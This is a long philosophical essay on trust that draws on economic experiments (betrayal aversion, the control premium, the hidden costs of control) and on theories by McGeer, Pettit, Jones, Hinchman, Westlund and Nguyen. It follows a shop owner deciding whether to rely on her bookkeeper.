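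The 2020 paper considers an opposite influence called principled trustfulness. People feel uneasy about signalling distrust, so they may trust a stranger whom they privately doubt. This might help explain the conflicting results. Bohnet and Zeckhauser did not tell the strangers that anyone was naming a minimum probability, so a high answer insulted nobody. But someone who refuses to hand over money has turned down a particular person. The shop owner would be doing the same, since she would have to tell her bookkeeper, or let him work out, that she doesn't want him near the account.

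Making betrayal less likely or less costly is predicted to increase trust, but Bohnet, Herrmann and Zeckhauser found in *The Elasticity of Trust* that such changes affected trust more in Switzerland and the United States than in Kuwait, Oman and the United Arab Emirates. Insuring people against part of the loss may therefore persuade more of them to trust in one country than in another. Overall, it is fairly clear that many people treat trusting a person differently from betting on a lottery with the same odds, but much less clear that they usually want better odds before trusting the person.

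### What people pay to keep control

Unlike Bohnet and Zeckhauser's participants, the shop owner can do the job herself. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, measured how much people will pay for that option. Participants bet on whether they or a partner would answer a quiz question correctly. Given their beliefs about their own and their partner's chances, they would have maximised their expected winnings by betting on themselves 56.4% of the time. They bet on themselves 64.9% of the time. The average participant was willing to give up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

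In the experiment described in the working paper by Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), each participant looked at every question for 15 seconds and estimated how likely she was to answer her own questions correctly, and how likely her partner was to answer his. She learned only afterwards that she would choose between bets on their answers, each paying $20 if the answer was correct. She saw her estimates again when choosing. Overconfidence could not explain why someone chose the less likely bet, because by her own estimate she was giving up money.

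There was a limit to what people would pay for control. When one bet was more than 20 percentage points more likely to pay out than the other, they almost always chose it. Many paid nothing for control, and a few paid to avoid it. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023) also found large differences between people in a large online sample, and a preference for making one's own choices for its own sake.

The true price of keeping control may be somewhat higher than these figures. Owens and colleagues used bets to elicit people's estimates of their own chances, and they suspected that people who like to depend on their own performance would exaggerate in those bets. That would make a later choice to keep control look cheaper than it was. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* found that people did exaggerate in this way, reporting beliefs about themselves 18% higher than their true beliefs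 because they wanted control.

The partner in the quiz had nothing to gain by failing, so fear of betrayal can't explain the result. But the result doesn't show that a wish for control explains what Bohnet and Zeckhauser found. Their participants had no control over the urn either, so those who preferred it to a stranger were not keeping control for themselves. If control mattered there, it was because they did not want another person to have it.

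A preference for control could keep the shop owner from delegating even when the bet is a good one. If she would pay £10 a month to keep the payments in her own hands, p must exceed 0.91, as if she had hired the accountant who catches nothing. She would be making a mistake if she overrated her own bookkeeping, but if she knows that the bookkeeper is better and still wants to do the work, she may just be paying for something she likes. She might also accept a compromise. *Don't patronize me!* cites research showing that people refuse to use algorithms that predict far better than they do unless they can adjust the result a little.

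### Is trust only a probability?

If trusting is making a favourable bet, we may not need the word "trust". The economist Oliver Williamson argued that social scientists should stop using it for commercial dealings. Castelfranchi and Falcone quote him as saying that "calculative trust is a contradiction in terms". He thought that people who calculate are dealing with risk, and that calling this trust only makes commerce sound kinder than it is. He kept the word for special relationships between family, friends and lovers.

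Williamson applied this even to one of Coleman's saddest examples, in which a schoolgirl let a boy she hardly knew walk her home through a wood, and he assaulted her. Williamson thought that she miscalculated the risk or could not think of a polite way to refuse, and that saying she trusted him adds nothing.

Castelfranchi and Falcone deny that trust is only a subjective probability, though they agree that the word would be redundant if it were. They argue that the probability has to be based on something. They imagine the girl's father asking his son about the boy. The father would ask about the boy's character and upbringing, not how likely an assault was, and he would not care about the colour of the boy's car. A theory that starts with a probability can't explain why some facts should change it and others shouldn't.

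Castelfranchi and Falcone also argue that the source of the risk matters even when p stays the same. An owner might put p at 0.85 because the bookkeeper sometimes misreads invoices, because he might steal, or because the bank's software sometimes sends money astray. Training may help with the first problem and changing banks may help with the third, but neither will do much about theft. They call the software an external source of risk, and the bookkeeper's competence and motives internal ones. They think a person may accept a risk from one source but refuse an equal risk from another.

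The accountant's value also depends on why the bookkeeper fails. She may catch 80% of honest mistakes but only 20% of thefts, since a thief can forge invoices. If theft is the only risk, then at p = 0.85 the owner has an expected loss of £33 a month instead of an expected gain of £48. So even an owner who treats delegation purely as a gamble can't decide whether to delegate without some idea of why the bookkeeper might fail.

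Williamson could reply that the owner needs a better calculation, with separate probabilities for slips and theft and the chance of catching each. This seems right, within limits. Castelfranchi and Falcone show that a single number leaves out too much, but a calculation with several numbers might still not need the word "trust". The father's questions about the boy's character would then just be a way of estimating those numbers.

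Karen Jones's objection applies to the longer list as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she uses the name "risk-assessment views" for theories on which people trust someone whenever they think the risk of relying on that person is low. On these views, the trustee must be motivated to do the job, but his reasons don't matter. Jones objects that these theories lose the difference between trust and mere reliance. Suppose the owner's timer works 999 nights in 1,000 and her bookkeeper gets 950 payments in 1,000 right. On these theories, the owner would trust the timer more than the bookkeeper, but most philosophers would deny that she can trust a timer at all.

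A defender of the risk view could try to account for the difference by adding the pain of betrayal to L, as Bohnet and Zeckhauser do. The bookkeeper's theft would then count as a larger loss than the timer's failure, even if the money lost were the same. But to know when to add this pain, the owner must already know which failures are betrayals, and she can't learn that from the calculation. The conflicting experiments don't help the risk view, because whether people ask for better odds from a stranger or accept worse ones, they are responding to something besides the money and the odds. But this is only evidence about how people behave, and Williamson might say that they would do better to ignore the difference.

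Simpson imagines an egoist who cares about other people only when they affect her own welfare. She could accept every calculation about when relying on others benefits her, and could even prefer trust to threats because it takes less effort. But she would miss the respect for the other person that trust expresses. If she employed a bookkeeper and threats would make him slightly more reliable with no extra effort, she would have no reason not to use them. Most people would think that an owner who treats her bookkeeper as a tool loses something, even if every payment arrives on time.

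Treating the decision as a bet also leaves out how the bookkeeper reacts to it. A lottery's odds stay the same whoever buys a ticket, but a bookkeeper may work differently once he knows that someone is relying on him. Castelfranchi and Falcone criticise theories on which trusting someone always gives him a selfish reason to let the trustor down, and point out that it may instead give him a reason not to. If so, the owner who refused at p = 0.85 may have turned down a bet that relying on him would have made favourable.

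## How being relied on can move the trusted party

The shop owner kept the account to herself because she put the bookkeeper's chance of doing the job well at 0.85 and needed more than 0.9. But if he would take more care once he saw she was counting on him, she should base her decision on his chance of doing well if she hands the account over. If that chance is 0.92, she can expect to gain £20 a month instead of losing £50. The philosophers Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit built a theory of trust on this possibility. They call it the empowering theory because it holds that trusting someone can help make him trustworthy.

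### Reliance as a reason

McGeer and Pettit set three conditions for trust. First, the trustor relies on the trustee manifestly, so he can see that she does. Second, she assumes he will treat her reliance as a reason to do voluntarily what she relies on him to do. Third, this assumption helps explain why she relies on him.

In one of their examples, a woman eating alone in a restaurant asks the stranger at the next table to watch her laptop while she is away. She knows nothing about his character, but she thinks her request gives him a new reason to watch it, and that he will probably act on that reason. If she had left without asking, hoping his presence would deter thieves, she would have relied on him without giving him that reason.

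The word "voluntarily" excludes threats. If two roughnecks who work for her stand at the door and stare at the stranger, he has an excellent reason to leave the laptop alone, but that reason is his fear of them.

The third condition excludes people who would have relied on the trustee anyway. Suppose a woman openly counts on a friend to come to a demonstration, but only because he has never missed a march for this cause. She may think that letting her down would bother him a little, but her reliance rests on his politics. On McGeer and Pettit's account, she predicts that he will come but does not trust him to. The condition requires only that the assumption that being relied on will move the trustee helps to explain the reliance, so a shop owner can trust her bookkeeper even if she relies on him partly because of his excellent references. This makes the condition less strict than it may seem,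 since most trustors have several grounds for relying on someone and could not say which of them led them to do so.

### A capacity that trusting can strengthen

McGeer and Pettit call the trustee's side of this "trust-responsiveness" and treat it as a capacity that must be both dependable and durable. A thermostat has a capacity of this kind. It turns the heating on when the room gets cold, whether because of frost or an open window, and it will do the same next week. A heater that merely happens to be on during a frost has no such capacity. Similarly, a bookkeeper who takes care this month only because he is in a good mood is not trust-responsive. The owner's reliance would have to move him in busy months as well as quiet ones, and next year as well as this year.

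In *The Cunning of Trust* (1995), Pettit suggested that the desire for other people's good opinion sustains the capacity to be moved by being relied on. By relying on someone openly, a trustor shows that she thinks well of him, and he stands to lose her good opinion if he fails her. The argument is cunning because the trusted party needs no noble motive, but it invites an old objection. In Plato's *Republic*, the shepherd Gyges finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to kill the king and take his throne. If a bookkeeper who cared only about the owner's opinion had such a ring, he would have no reason to honor her trust.

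One reply is that a capacity can be real even though it needs outside support. A thermostat that stops working in a power cut was still able to regulate the temperature before it. Trust-responsiveness might depend on the desire for good opinion in the same way, and since nobody has the ring, that support seldom fails. This reply is less reassuring in the shop than in the restaurant. The woman in the restaurant will certainly find out if her laptop has gone, but a bookkeeper with discretion can pass off a favour to a friend as an honest choice about cash flow, so he has something like the ring for an hour or two every week. The shop's owner is safer if he has come to care directly about her reliance on him.

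McGeer and Pettit think that trusting people is one way to make them trustworthy. Alfano is more cautious in *Normative trust as an equivalence relation*, where he writes that trusting people can lead them to become trustworthy, "or at least simulate" trustworthiness. A bookkeeper who simulates it pays the bills as well as a trustworthy one while anyone is watching. He may also get into the habit, and people may often become trustworthy by first simulating it.

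Therapeutic trust depends on such change over time. In McGeer's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, parents lend the family car to teenagers who they think "may well abuse" this trust, hoping to make them more responsible "in the fullness of time". A teenager who brings the car back undamaged has had some practice at being responsible and has some evidence that she is a responsible person. The loan is worth the risk only because these benefits extend to many later occasions.

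The shop owner could do the same on a smaller scale by giving a new bookkeeper the £50 bills first. This limits what she can lose while he learns, but he can also infer from the limit that she trusts him only a little so far. If her good opinion is what motivates him, that gives him less motivation than fuller trust would.

### Jones on counting on someone

Karen Jones reached a similar idea by asking what makes a person trustworthy. In 1996 she held that trusting someone involves optimism about that person's good will and the expectation that she will be "favorably moved by the thought that [we are] counting on her". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones added the expectation to explain why people sometimes resent being trusted. People may well mind being counted on, even though they don't mind being thought kind.

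By 2012 Jones had dropped the requirement of good will. If good will means friendly feeling, it is too narrow, because people trust strangers who feel little for them. If it also covers motives such as conscientiousness, it becomes "a meaningless catchall" for any positive motive. She kept the idea that the trusted person is moved by being counted on, and made it the centre of her account. On this later view, a trustworthy person is competent and responds directly to the fact that someone is counting on her, taking it as a compelling reason to do what they are counting on her to do. Trustworthiness in this sense does not amount to a virtue, since a burglar can be trustworthy to the rest of his gang.

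The word "directly" separates Jones's account from Pettit's 1995 argument. If a bookkeeper pays the bills to keep the owner's admiration, her reliance on him matters to him only as a way of keeping it. Jones would not call him trustworthy, but Pettit's argument can rely on his desire for admiration. Jones's account also asks less of the trustor, who need not have any idea what moves the trustee. A shopper who stays with a crying toddler until his father comes back is responding to the toddler's dependence on her, although he has made no assumptions about her reasons.

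### What control does to the person controlled

If being relied on can move people to do better, signs of doubt might move them to do worse. Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested this with a laboratory game in *The Hidden Costs of Control*. A trustee had 120 points and could give any number of them to a trustor, who received two points for each one given. Before the trustee decided, the trustor could impose a minimum or leave the choice free. A purely selfish trustee would give only what was required, so a trustor who expected selfishness should always have imposed a minimum.

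Each trustee said in advance how much he would give if left free and if controlled. When the minimum was 5 points, trustees gave about 25 on average if free and about 12 if controlled. With a minimum of 10, they gave about 23 and 18. With a minimum of 20, they gave more if controlled, about 25 compared with 17 if free. Over the whole experiment, most trustees gave less when controlled, but the highest minimum raised the amounts from those who would otherwise have given little by enough that trustors received more by controlling. When Kosfeld and Falk asked trustees about the decision to control them, most of those who had reacted badly called it a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose.

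In another version, the experimenters imposed the minimum of 10, and trustees gave more than they did when the trustor had chosen it, so the restriction alone did not explain the drop. Trustees seem to have minded what the choice implied about them, and they may have read too much into it. A trustor who sets a minimum for a stranger may have no view of him yet and be waiting to form one. D'Cruz, in *Trust and Distrust*, distinguishes this from distrust. The shop owner could avoid some of this offence if her bank required the accountant's Friday visits, because the bookkeeper could not take them personally.

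In *Hidden Costs of Control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) later repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 participants in all. They again found that control made many people less generous, but this loss was usually smaller than the gain from imposing the minimum on everyone else.

The same trade-off arises in the shop. Suppose the bookkeeper would do well in 92 months out of 100 if the owner left him alone, which makes relying on him worth £20 a month to her. If she uses the accountant, who charges £10 and catches 80% of failures, she still does better than this unless the visits annoy the bookkeeper so much that he does well in fewer than 75 months out of 100, which would be a very large reaction. A good check can be worth using even if it causes some resentment, but a weak one may lose more through reduced goodwill than it saves, as the minimum of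 5 points did in the original experiment.

### Does trust fulfil itself?

Experiments on control show how people react to being doubted. In *The Self-Fulfilling Property of Trust*, Bacharach, Guerra and Zizzo (2007) asked whether people are more likely to do what someone trusts them to do if they think she is more confident that they will. They ran ten sessions in Oxford, each with four trustors and four trustees. Each trustor played one round with each trustee, for a total of 160 plays.

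In all three versions of the game, if the trustor trusted the trustee and he kept faith, each got £3. If he broke faith, he got £4.50 and she lost £3. The versions differed only in what happened if she did not trust him. In the gratuitous version, he still got £3, so her trust could benefit him only if he broke faith. In the kind version, he got nothing, so her trust gave him a chance to earn money. In the needy version, he also got nothing and she lost £1.50, so she had a reason of her own to trust him.

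Each trustor said how confident she was in her trustee, but he wasn't told her answer, because that would have tempted her to exaggerate. Instead, he saw the average confidence of the three other trustors in his session. He then guessed what his own trustor had said and was paid for accuracy, and the two made their choices at the same time. The last two columns of the table give Bacharach and colleagues' estimates of the chance that a trustee would keep faith if he thought his trustor had no confidence in him, and if he thought she had complete confidence.

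| Version | If she withheld trust | Trustees who kept faith | Estimate at no confidence | Estimate at full confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratuitous | She gets £0, he gets £3 | 27% | 21% | 21% |
| Kind | Both get £0 | 40% | 21% | 70% |
| Needy | She loses £1.50, he gets £0 | 52% | 21% | 92% |

About a fifth of trustees would apparently keep faith with a truster who expected nothing of them. The truster's confidence mattered a great deal when her trust benefited the trustee or when she needed to trust him, but it had no effect otherwise. The paper suggests that trustees respond to confidence only when they have some sympathy or respect for the person who shows it. Without these, a trustee may feel that the truster is "taking him for granted".

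This result complicates the restaurant example. The stranger gains nothing by watching a laptop, so the woman's trust is no kindness to him. If he is like the participants, he will respond to her trust mainly because he can see that she needs help.

These figures alone do not show that confidence caused the good conduct. An honest trustee may assume that most people are honest and that trustors know this, in which case his honesty would explain his guess, rather than the reverse. Bacharach and colleagues reply that such projection should produce the same relation between guesses and conduct in all three versions, but they found that the relation differed. This is a fair point against the simplest form of the objection. However, there were only 40 trustees, and the difference between the kind and needy versions was barely statistically significant.

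A more direct test is to tell trustees what their own trustors expect and see whether they change how much they return. In *Is mistrust self-fulfilling?* (Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales, 2009), a trustor could keep $50 or send it to a trustee, who would then have $150 and could return any amount. The 52 trustees, all business students, decided once without knowing what the trustor expected back and once after learning it. Those who learned that the trustor expected less than $10 cut what they returned from $53.75 to $40.63 on average. Those who learned that the trustor expected more than $70 raised it from $52.14 to $58.29, but that rise could easily have been chance, and 61% of this group returned the same amount both times.

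So the evidence that low expectations make people behave worse is stronger than the evidence that high ones make them behave better, though even the former is disputed. Reuben and colleagues report that Ellingsen and others, in an earlier experiment, also showed trustees what trustors expected but found no significant link between those expectations and the amounts returned. Reuben and colleagues suspect that the trustees doubted the figures, because the instructions highlighted that trustors did not know anyone would see them.

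For the owner, this supports a modest version of the empowering theory. She should probably avoid telling the bookkeeper that she expects him to do the accounts badly, but she can't count on raising his figure from 0.85 to 0.92 by telling him she has faith in him. None of these experiments tests the bolder claim behind therapeutic trust, that trust makes people more trustworthy over the years. The Oxford participants played four rounds in under an hour and never learned between rounds what anyone had chosen.

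### Trust that nobody shows

Many people trust without showing it. A man may trust his sister not to read his diary and never mention the diary to her. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a form of trust that need not be shown to anyone. On his account, someone trusts when she stops asking whether a thing will do its job, and she can take this attitude to a climbing rope or an online calendar as well as to a person. If that is trust, McGeer and Pettit's first condition is not necessary for it.

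They could answer that reliance can be manifest without being announced. The sister knows that the diary is in an unlocked drawer, and her brother knows that she knows. This answer covers many silent cases, but not all. If he has forgotten that she has a key to his flat, he can't be showing her that he relies on her by leaving the diary there, yet she would betray him by reading it. The theory works better as an account of one important kind of trust, the kind that can change how the trustee acts. A separate question is whether the capacity to respond to trust also distinguishes trust from mere reliance.

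### Trust that nobody wants

People can also trust others who would much rather not be trusted. Bacharach and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, in which someone impulsively goes away for the weekend and leaves a neighbour a note asking him to feed the cat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a person who is trusted to help hide a murder. If another person's reliance always gave us a compelling reason to act, anyone could impose tasks on us by leaving a note.

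Reliance may be a reason to help with the murder, but there are far better reasons not to, and a trust-responsive person can see this. The cat is a harder case, because feeding it is harmless and the neighbour may feel that he has to. The problem seems to be that the note gave him no chance to refuse. The woman in the restaurant asks first, so the stranger can say that he is about to leave. Jones also thinks that trustworthy people should let others know what they can and can't be counted on to do. A bookkeeper who tells the owner that he does not handle tax has not let her down when the tax return is late, even if she was hoping he would do it.

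This suggests that commitments matter more than responsiveness in some settings, particularly where many people who want different things rely on one person. Festenstein (2019), in *Political Trust, Commitment and Responsiveness*, argues that a conception of trust based on fulfilling commitments suits politics better than one based on responsiveness. A finance minister can't respond both to voters who are counting on her to cut taxes and to voters who are counting on her to raise pensions, but she can keep the promises she made. The bookkeeper has the same problem, since a dozen suppliers may all be relying on him to pay them first.

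### Displayed trust as a tool

If showing trust moves others to help, people will show it to get what they want. The confidence trickster, a standard problem for theories based on good will, is therefore a problem here too. Suppose he tells a tourist that someone has stolen his wallet and that he is counting on her to lend him his train fare home. He relies on her, he assumes that his reliance will influence her, and he makes the attempt because he assumes this. He seems to meet all three conditions, though hardly anyone would say that he trusts her.

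The best answer is probably that his reliance is not really manifest. She thinks he is relying on her to help a stranded traveller, when he is relying on her to believe a lie. But this answer doesn't cover people who manipulate others openly. Suppose an owner says "I'm counting on you" every Friday at five to get an hour of unpaid work out of a conscientious bookkeeper. She hides nothing, and she may even trust him. The theory explains well why this works on him, but under it his only protection is the judgement to see that her reliance is a poor reason to stay.

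Trustees have some defence against insincere claims of trust, because they know such claims are easy to make. Bacharach and colleagues quote a 2001 census notice that told people "We're counting on you", which gave readers little evidence that anyone was relying on them. Choosing to rely on someone when one could have done otherwise is more convincing, because a trustor who did not expect the trustee to keep faith would seldom take the risk. An owner who gives her bookkeeper control of an account she could have kept shows him more trust than she would by praising his honesty while checking every payment. If he later finds a hidden log of everything he has done, he will probably discount both her praise and her decision to give him the account.

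## How trusting lets another's judgement guide one's own

Openly relying on someone can change what he does, and trusting him can also change what the trustor believes and does. Suppose the shop owner has always paid the oldest bills first, and her bookkeeper tells her that she is missing the discounts some suppliers give for early payment. If she relied on him only to make the payments, she could ignore the remark. If she trusts his judgement, she will at least reconsider her rule, and she may drop it before she has worked through the figures. Some philosophers think her trust requires her to stay alert to signs that he does not deserve it, while others think trusting him means she has stopped asking whether he does.

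### Self-government and outside criticism

For philosophers, autonomy means governing oneself. Hinchman and Westlund (2023), in *Trust, Mistrust, and Autonomy*, argue in three steps that a person can't do this properly unless she trusts others, even though letting them guide her may seem to take away some of her autonomy.

Hinchman and Westlund begin by claiming that governing oneself requires being answerable to outside criticism. Anyone can misjudge what she has reason to do, and other people can often see mistakes that she can't. If the owner treats her own view as final, she will go on paying the oldest bills first even though she has good reason to stop. She would be following her own judgement, but Hinchman and Westlund regard such rigidity as a failure of autonomy.

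Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, argues that being answerable takes more than skill in argument. A deeply deferential person may argue very well, but she treats any challenge to the way she lives as a question for whomever she defers to. An answerable person thinks she owes the answer herself. She need not win the argument, or ever have been challenged, because what matters is how she would respond. Westlund thinks this takes some humility, so too much confidence can damage autonomy, as can too little.

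The next step in the argument is that answerability requires openness to influence, which here means a readiness to let someone else's judgement change one's own. Hinchman and Westlund imagine a ruler who lets nobody question his decisions but employs a scribe to remind him which laws he was planning to pass. The scribe can correct him, but only about his earlier intentions. The ruler relies on the scribe much as other people rely on an alarm clock, and remains as closed to criticism as before.

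Finally, they argue that openness requires trust. The bookkeeper's criticism might correct the owner's judgement, so she can't use that same judgement to establish that he is a good critic before she listens to him. She therefore has to start from trust. She needs no prior evidence that he is trustworthy, and uses her judgement to decide whom not to trust, by responding to evidence of untrustworthiness. Such evidence would include his refusing to take her view seriously, or her discovering that he has a cousin among the suppliers he wants to pay early, but not merely his disagreeing with her.

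One objection is that people can be answerable without being autonomous. The chapter *Answerability* argues that answerability may be enough for moral responsibility but not for autonomy, which also depends on a person's circumstances. This could be true without undermining the argument, because Hinchman and Westlund need answerability to be only one condition of autonomy.

The step from openness to trust is harder to assess, because "trust" is used here in a modest sense. Hinchman and Westlund explain that trusting a critic's view means treating it as worth entertaining, knowing that it might change one's mind, rather than taking it to be correct. So they show that a self-governing owner should listen to her bookkeeper, but not that she should hand him the account. She could listen carefully to a competitor's criticism of her shop and still trust him with nothing. Simion and Willard-Kyle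 defend a default that does extend to tasks. They hold, roughly, that we are entitled to trust someone to do something if a norm in force requires it of that person, unless we have some reason not to. The owner could then trust a bookkeeper to keep honest books because his job requires it, though it would not follow that she must.

### Three ways to exploit trust

An owner who is open to her bookkeeper's influence is also open to manipulation. Hinchman and Westlund distinguish three ways someone might exploit her trust, and they think only one raises a deep problem about autonomy.

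If a business owner trusts a dishonest bookkeeper and leaves three suppliers' letters of complaint unopened, she is ignoring evidence she has, so her trust is unreasonable and the mistake is hers. Her trust is reasonable but unlucky if he forges receipts so well that nobody in her position could have caught him. He violates her autonomy by exploiting her capacity to trust, which autonomy requires. Blackmailers similarly exploit people's ability to respond to threats against what they value, and losing that ability would not make anyone more autonomous.

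The worst manipulators damage a person's capacity to judge evidence. The main example, from Pérez de Calleja's *Autonomy and Indoctrination* (2019), draws on research about young people whom ISIS had radicalised online. According to Hinchman and Westlund, these recruits were not closed-minded. They thought they owed answers to people who challenged their views, and this drew them into long conversations with recruiters. The recruiters used conspiracy theories to turn them against family, friends and people in authority. The recruits came to depend on the recruiters emotionally and eventually trusted nobody else. It is hard to say whether such a convert has evidence against her recruiters, because she has lost the ability to recognise warning signs. Hinchman and Westlund compare this to gaslighting, in which a manipulator undermines someone's ability to judge that he has wronged her.

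A bookkeeper could do something similar on a small scale. He might tell the owner every few weeks that she is bad with numbers, that the accountant wants his job, and that the bank's alerts are usually wrong. After a year of this, she might take all her doubts about the accounts to him.

Pérez de Calleja thinks that the main theories of autonomy, including relational ones like Westlund's, can't explain what has gone wrong with the recruits. She proposes a further condition concerning a person's emotional state and emotional dependencies. Hinchman and Westlund reply that fear and anxiety matter here because of how they affect the capacity for reasonable trust. A patient who is terrified of an operation but still chooses her surgeon sensibly supports their reply, since her terror does not seem to make the choice less her own. A lonely recruit who sees the warning signs but can't bear to lose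 her only friends is harder for them to explain, because her judgement still works. They can include her only because, on their view, the capacity covers responding to such signs as well as noticing them, which brings their explanation fairly close to Pérez de Calleja's.

### Trustworthy people as custodians

Suppose a bookkeeper who could have manipulated the owner in this way was tempted but resisted. He still deserves her trust, since trustworthy people can be tempted. But she seems to have kept her autonomy by luck, because she could not have known what he was considering. Hinchman and Westlund answer this worry by requiring more of trustworthy people than other theorists do.

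They think that Karen Jones's view, on which a trustworthy person treats being counted on as a reason to do the job, is not quite right. Suppose a woman trusts her neighbour to water her patio plants while she is away, but it rains so hard that more water would harm them. If he leaves them alone, he betrays nobody, even though he has not done what she trusted him to do. He has been faithful to the purpose of her trust, which they both understood.

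Part of that point, they argue, is that the trustor should be reasonable in trusting. A trustworthy person therefore takes a "custodial" attitude to the trustor's autonomy, helping her to notice apparent signs that her trust is misplaced. Suppose the bookkeeper pays his brother's firm to repair the till because its quote was the lowest of three. If the owner discovers the payment later, she will have good reason to suspect him. A custodial bookkeeper tells her now and shows her the other two quotes. If he said nothing, he would still have spent her money well, but she would be trusting him only because she had not seen evidence that should have made her doubt him.

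Hinchman and Westlund compare the owner's position to a Gettier case, in which someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck, as when a person reads the right time from a stopped clock. Her trust can likewise be reasonable and successful without being successful *because* it is reasonable. Once the bookkeeper has shown her the quotes, her own good judgement helps to explain why her trust turned out well. Hinchman and Westlund call trust that succeeds in this way "apt", a term from Ernest Sosa's theory of knowledge. *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust*, by Carter, also uses Sosa's framework and treats trusting as a performance with an aim.

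Hinchman and Westlund limit custodial duties to evidence that might realistically reach the trustor and make her regret her trust. Without this limit the duties might seem endless, since almost anything could look suspicious to someone. The trustee's explanation can be brief, and she has to show concern about the evidence but need not succeed in explaining it away.

They mostly discuss trustees who are trustworthy, for whom the evidence is misleading. But some evidence is accurate. A bookkeeper who realises that he no longer understands the tax rules can't explain this away, and a custodial attitude would presumably lead him to tell the owner before she relied on him for her next return.

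A greater difficulty is that manipulators can behave in much the same way. A recruiter might warn a young woman that her parents will call him a fanatic, and then explain why they are mistaken. Like a custodian, he has brought her evidence against himself and told her why it is misleading. He differs from custodians in his aims, which she can't see, but she may be able to see whether he leaves her other ways of checking. The bookkeeper who hands over the quotes gives the owner two firms to ring, while the recruiter wants the young woman to stop listening to the people who might contradict him. The test is imperfect, since the two firms could be the brother's friends, but it is more useful than guessing whether someone is sincere.

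### Trust as an end to questioning

The unquestioning attitude that Nguyen counts as a form of trust has two levels. At the lower level, an owner who trusts her bookkeeper is disposed to accept immediately that the bookkeeper will pay the bills. At the higher level, she is disposed to set aside questions about whether she should accept it. Nguyen models this on Holton's theory of resolutions, in which someone who resolves to give up smoking intends both not to smoke and not to let anything deflect her from that intention. Resolutions and trust both save limited attention by letting people stop reconsidering a question.

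Nguyen gives the example of his own car accident, in which another driver lost control on a narrow country road and hit him head-on. Afterwards, his opinion of other drivers was as good as before, and he relied on them just as much whenever he drove. But he could no longer stop thinking about what they might do, and he describes this as losing his trust in them. New climbers may know that modern ropes hardly ever break but still worry halfway up the wall. One training method has them repeatedly jump off and let the rope catch them until they are bored. They had good evidence about the rope from the start, but they come to trust it once they stop thinking about it.

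Nguyen argues that whatever we stop questioning can work as part of our own thinking. He and his spouse keep a shared shopping list on their phones, and whichever of them is at the shop buys what is on it. He doesn't ask who added the onions or whether they need them. He treats the list like his own memory, so his spouse can add to his plans directly. Google, whose software stores the list, could also change his plans by adding or deleting an item.

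Nguyen also uses his account of trust to explain why people feel betrayed by objects. He would be annoyed if his bookshelf collapsed, but he expects he would react much more sharply if his car's steering failed. People who have lived through earthquakes sometimes say the ground betrayed them. The steering and the ground had become part of how people moved about, and Nguyen thinks their failure feels like the failure of one's own hands or memory. He calls our attitude to such things the "integrative stance".

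Baier's test of trust is whether the trustee can betray the trustor, and objects seem to fail it. Nguyen accepts the test but thinks there is more than one kind of betrayal. He doesn't think a steering column deserves moral criticism, and he offers his account as a description of one form of trust alongside those that involve good will or commitment. So he and Baier disagree less than first appears. If betrayal is a wrong that someone does to a trustor, objects can only seem to betray, though Nguyen explains well why they seem to. He also needs the other forms of trust to explain why a woman who has questioned her husband's fidelity for years can still feel betrayed when she learns of an affair.

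### Staying responsive without asking

Hinchman and Westlund require a trustor to keep responding to evidence of untrustworthiness, while Nguyen describes her as having closed the question, but these views seem compatible. All three agree that an owner need not search for evidence that her bookkeeper is honest. Hinchman and Westlund require only that she would stop trusting him if she had evidence against him, and Nguyen says that strong enough considerations can reopen the question. An owner who never thinks about her bookkeeper's honesty, but would think about it at once if she found a forged invoice, seems to satisfy all three.

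They still differ over weaker evidence. Nguyen says that a reason must be significantly stronger to end trust than to count against believing that the trustee will do the job. This makes sense for a single odd sign, but several weak signs can together be strong evidence. Suppose the owner puts the chance that the bookkeeper is doing his job well at 0.95 and, as before, needs 0.9 to leave him in charge. A supplier's statement then fails to match the books, which is twice as likely if he is doing the job badly. This lowers her estimate to just above 0.9, so she can reasonably let it pass. A second, unrelated sign of the same strength would lower it to 0.83, and a third to 0.70. But if she dismisses each sign as too weak to reopen the question, her estimate will stay at 0.95 however many she sees.

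Default trust that counter-evidence can defeat therefore satisfies both accounts only if the owner somehow keeps track of the signs she doesn't act on. She could put odd statements in a drawer and review them every few months. Nguyen's account leaves room for this. He imagines a researcher who studies how memory fails and worries about her own, but never doubts that she had toast for breakfast when she remembers having it. She questions her memory in general but trusts it in each instance. Similarly, the owner can accept every payment without question and still ask whether the bookkeeper is reliable at set times. Hinchman and Westlund could accept this too, provided that the bookkeeper can't do too much damage between reviews.

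Some philosophers think that trust resists contrary evidence more than this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Judith Baker holds that trusting a friend can require ignoring evidence of his guilt, a view that resembles Keren's. On Hinchman and Westlund's account, someone who ignores compelling evidence of a friend's guilt trusts unreasonably, however loyal she is. Philosophers have not settled how much of this resistance is part of trust itself. McKaughan and Howard-Snyder concluded that faith is necessarily resilient and trust is not, but Fischer (2024) questions that contrast in *Faith, Trust, and Proportionate Resilience*.

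Reviews do not help someone who can no longer recognise bad signs, and people can lose this ability without being manipulated. Nguyen mentions fitness trackers, whose daily scores can change why people exercise. Someone who once walked for pleasure may come to care about her number of steps. If she then asks whether the tracker has been good for her, she will probably look at her steps and conclude that it has, judging the tracker by a standard she got from it. A friend who had given her the standard could at least point this out, as a custodian should. Objects have no concern for anyone's autonomy, so a person who trusts one without question needs somebody else to raise doubts. Nguyen thinks people are often too quick to let new technology into their thinking, and he calls this a new form of gullibility.

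### Trusting only oneself

These risks may seem to show that a self-governing person should trust only herself. She could still consult other people, but she would accept what they said only after checking it. She would then have no trust in others for anyone to exploit.

Hinchman and Westlund answer that this replaces one risk with another, because her own judgement is fallible too and she would have given up the best means of correcting it. They note that self-absorbed people often hinder themselves and can need someone else's judgement to stop. Relying only on herself may also be no safer. The recruits were already cut off from their families when they came to depend entirely on the recruiters. A person who has stopped trusting everyone else has nobody to tell her when her judgement is getting worse.

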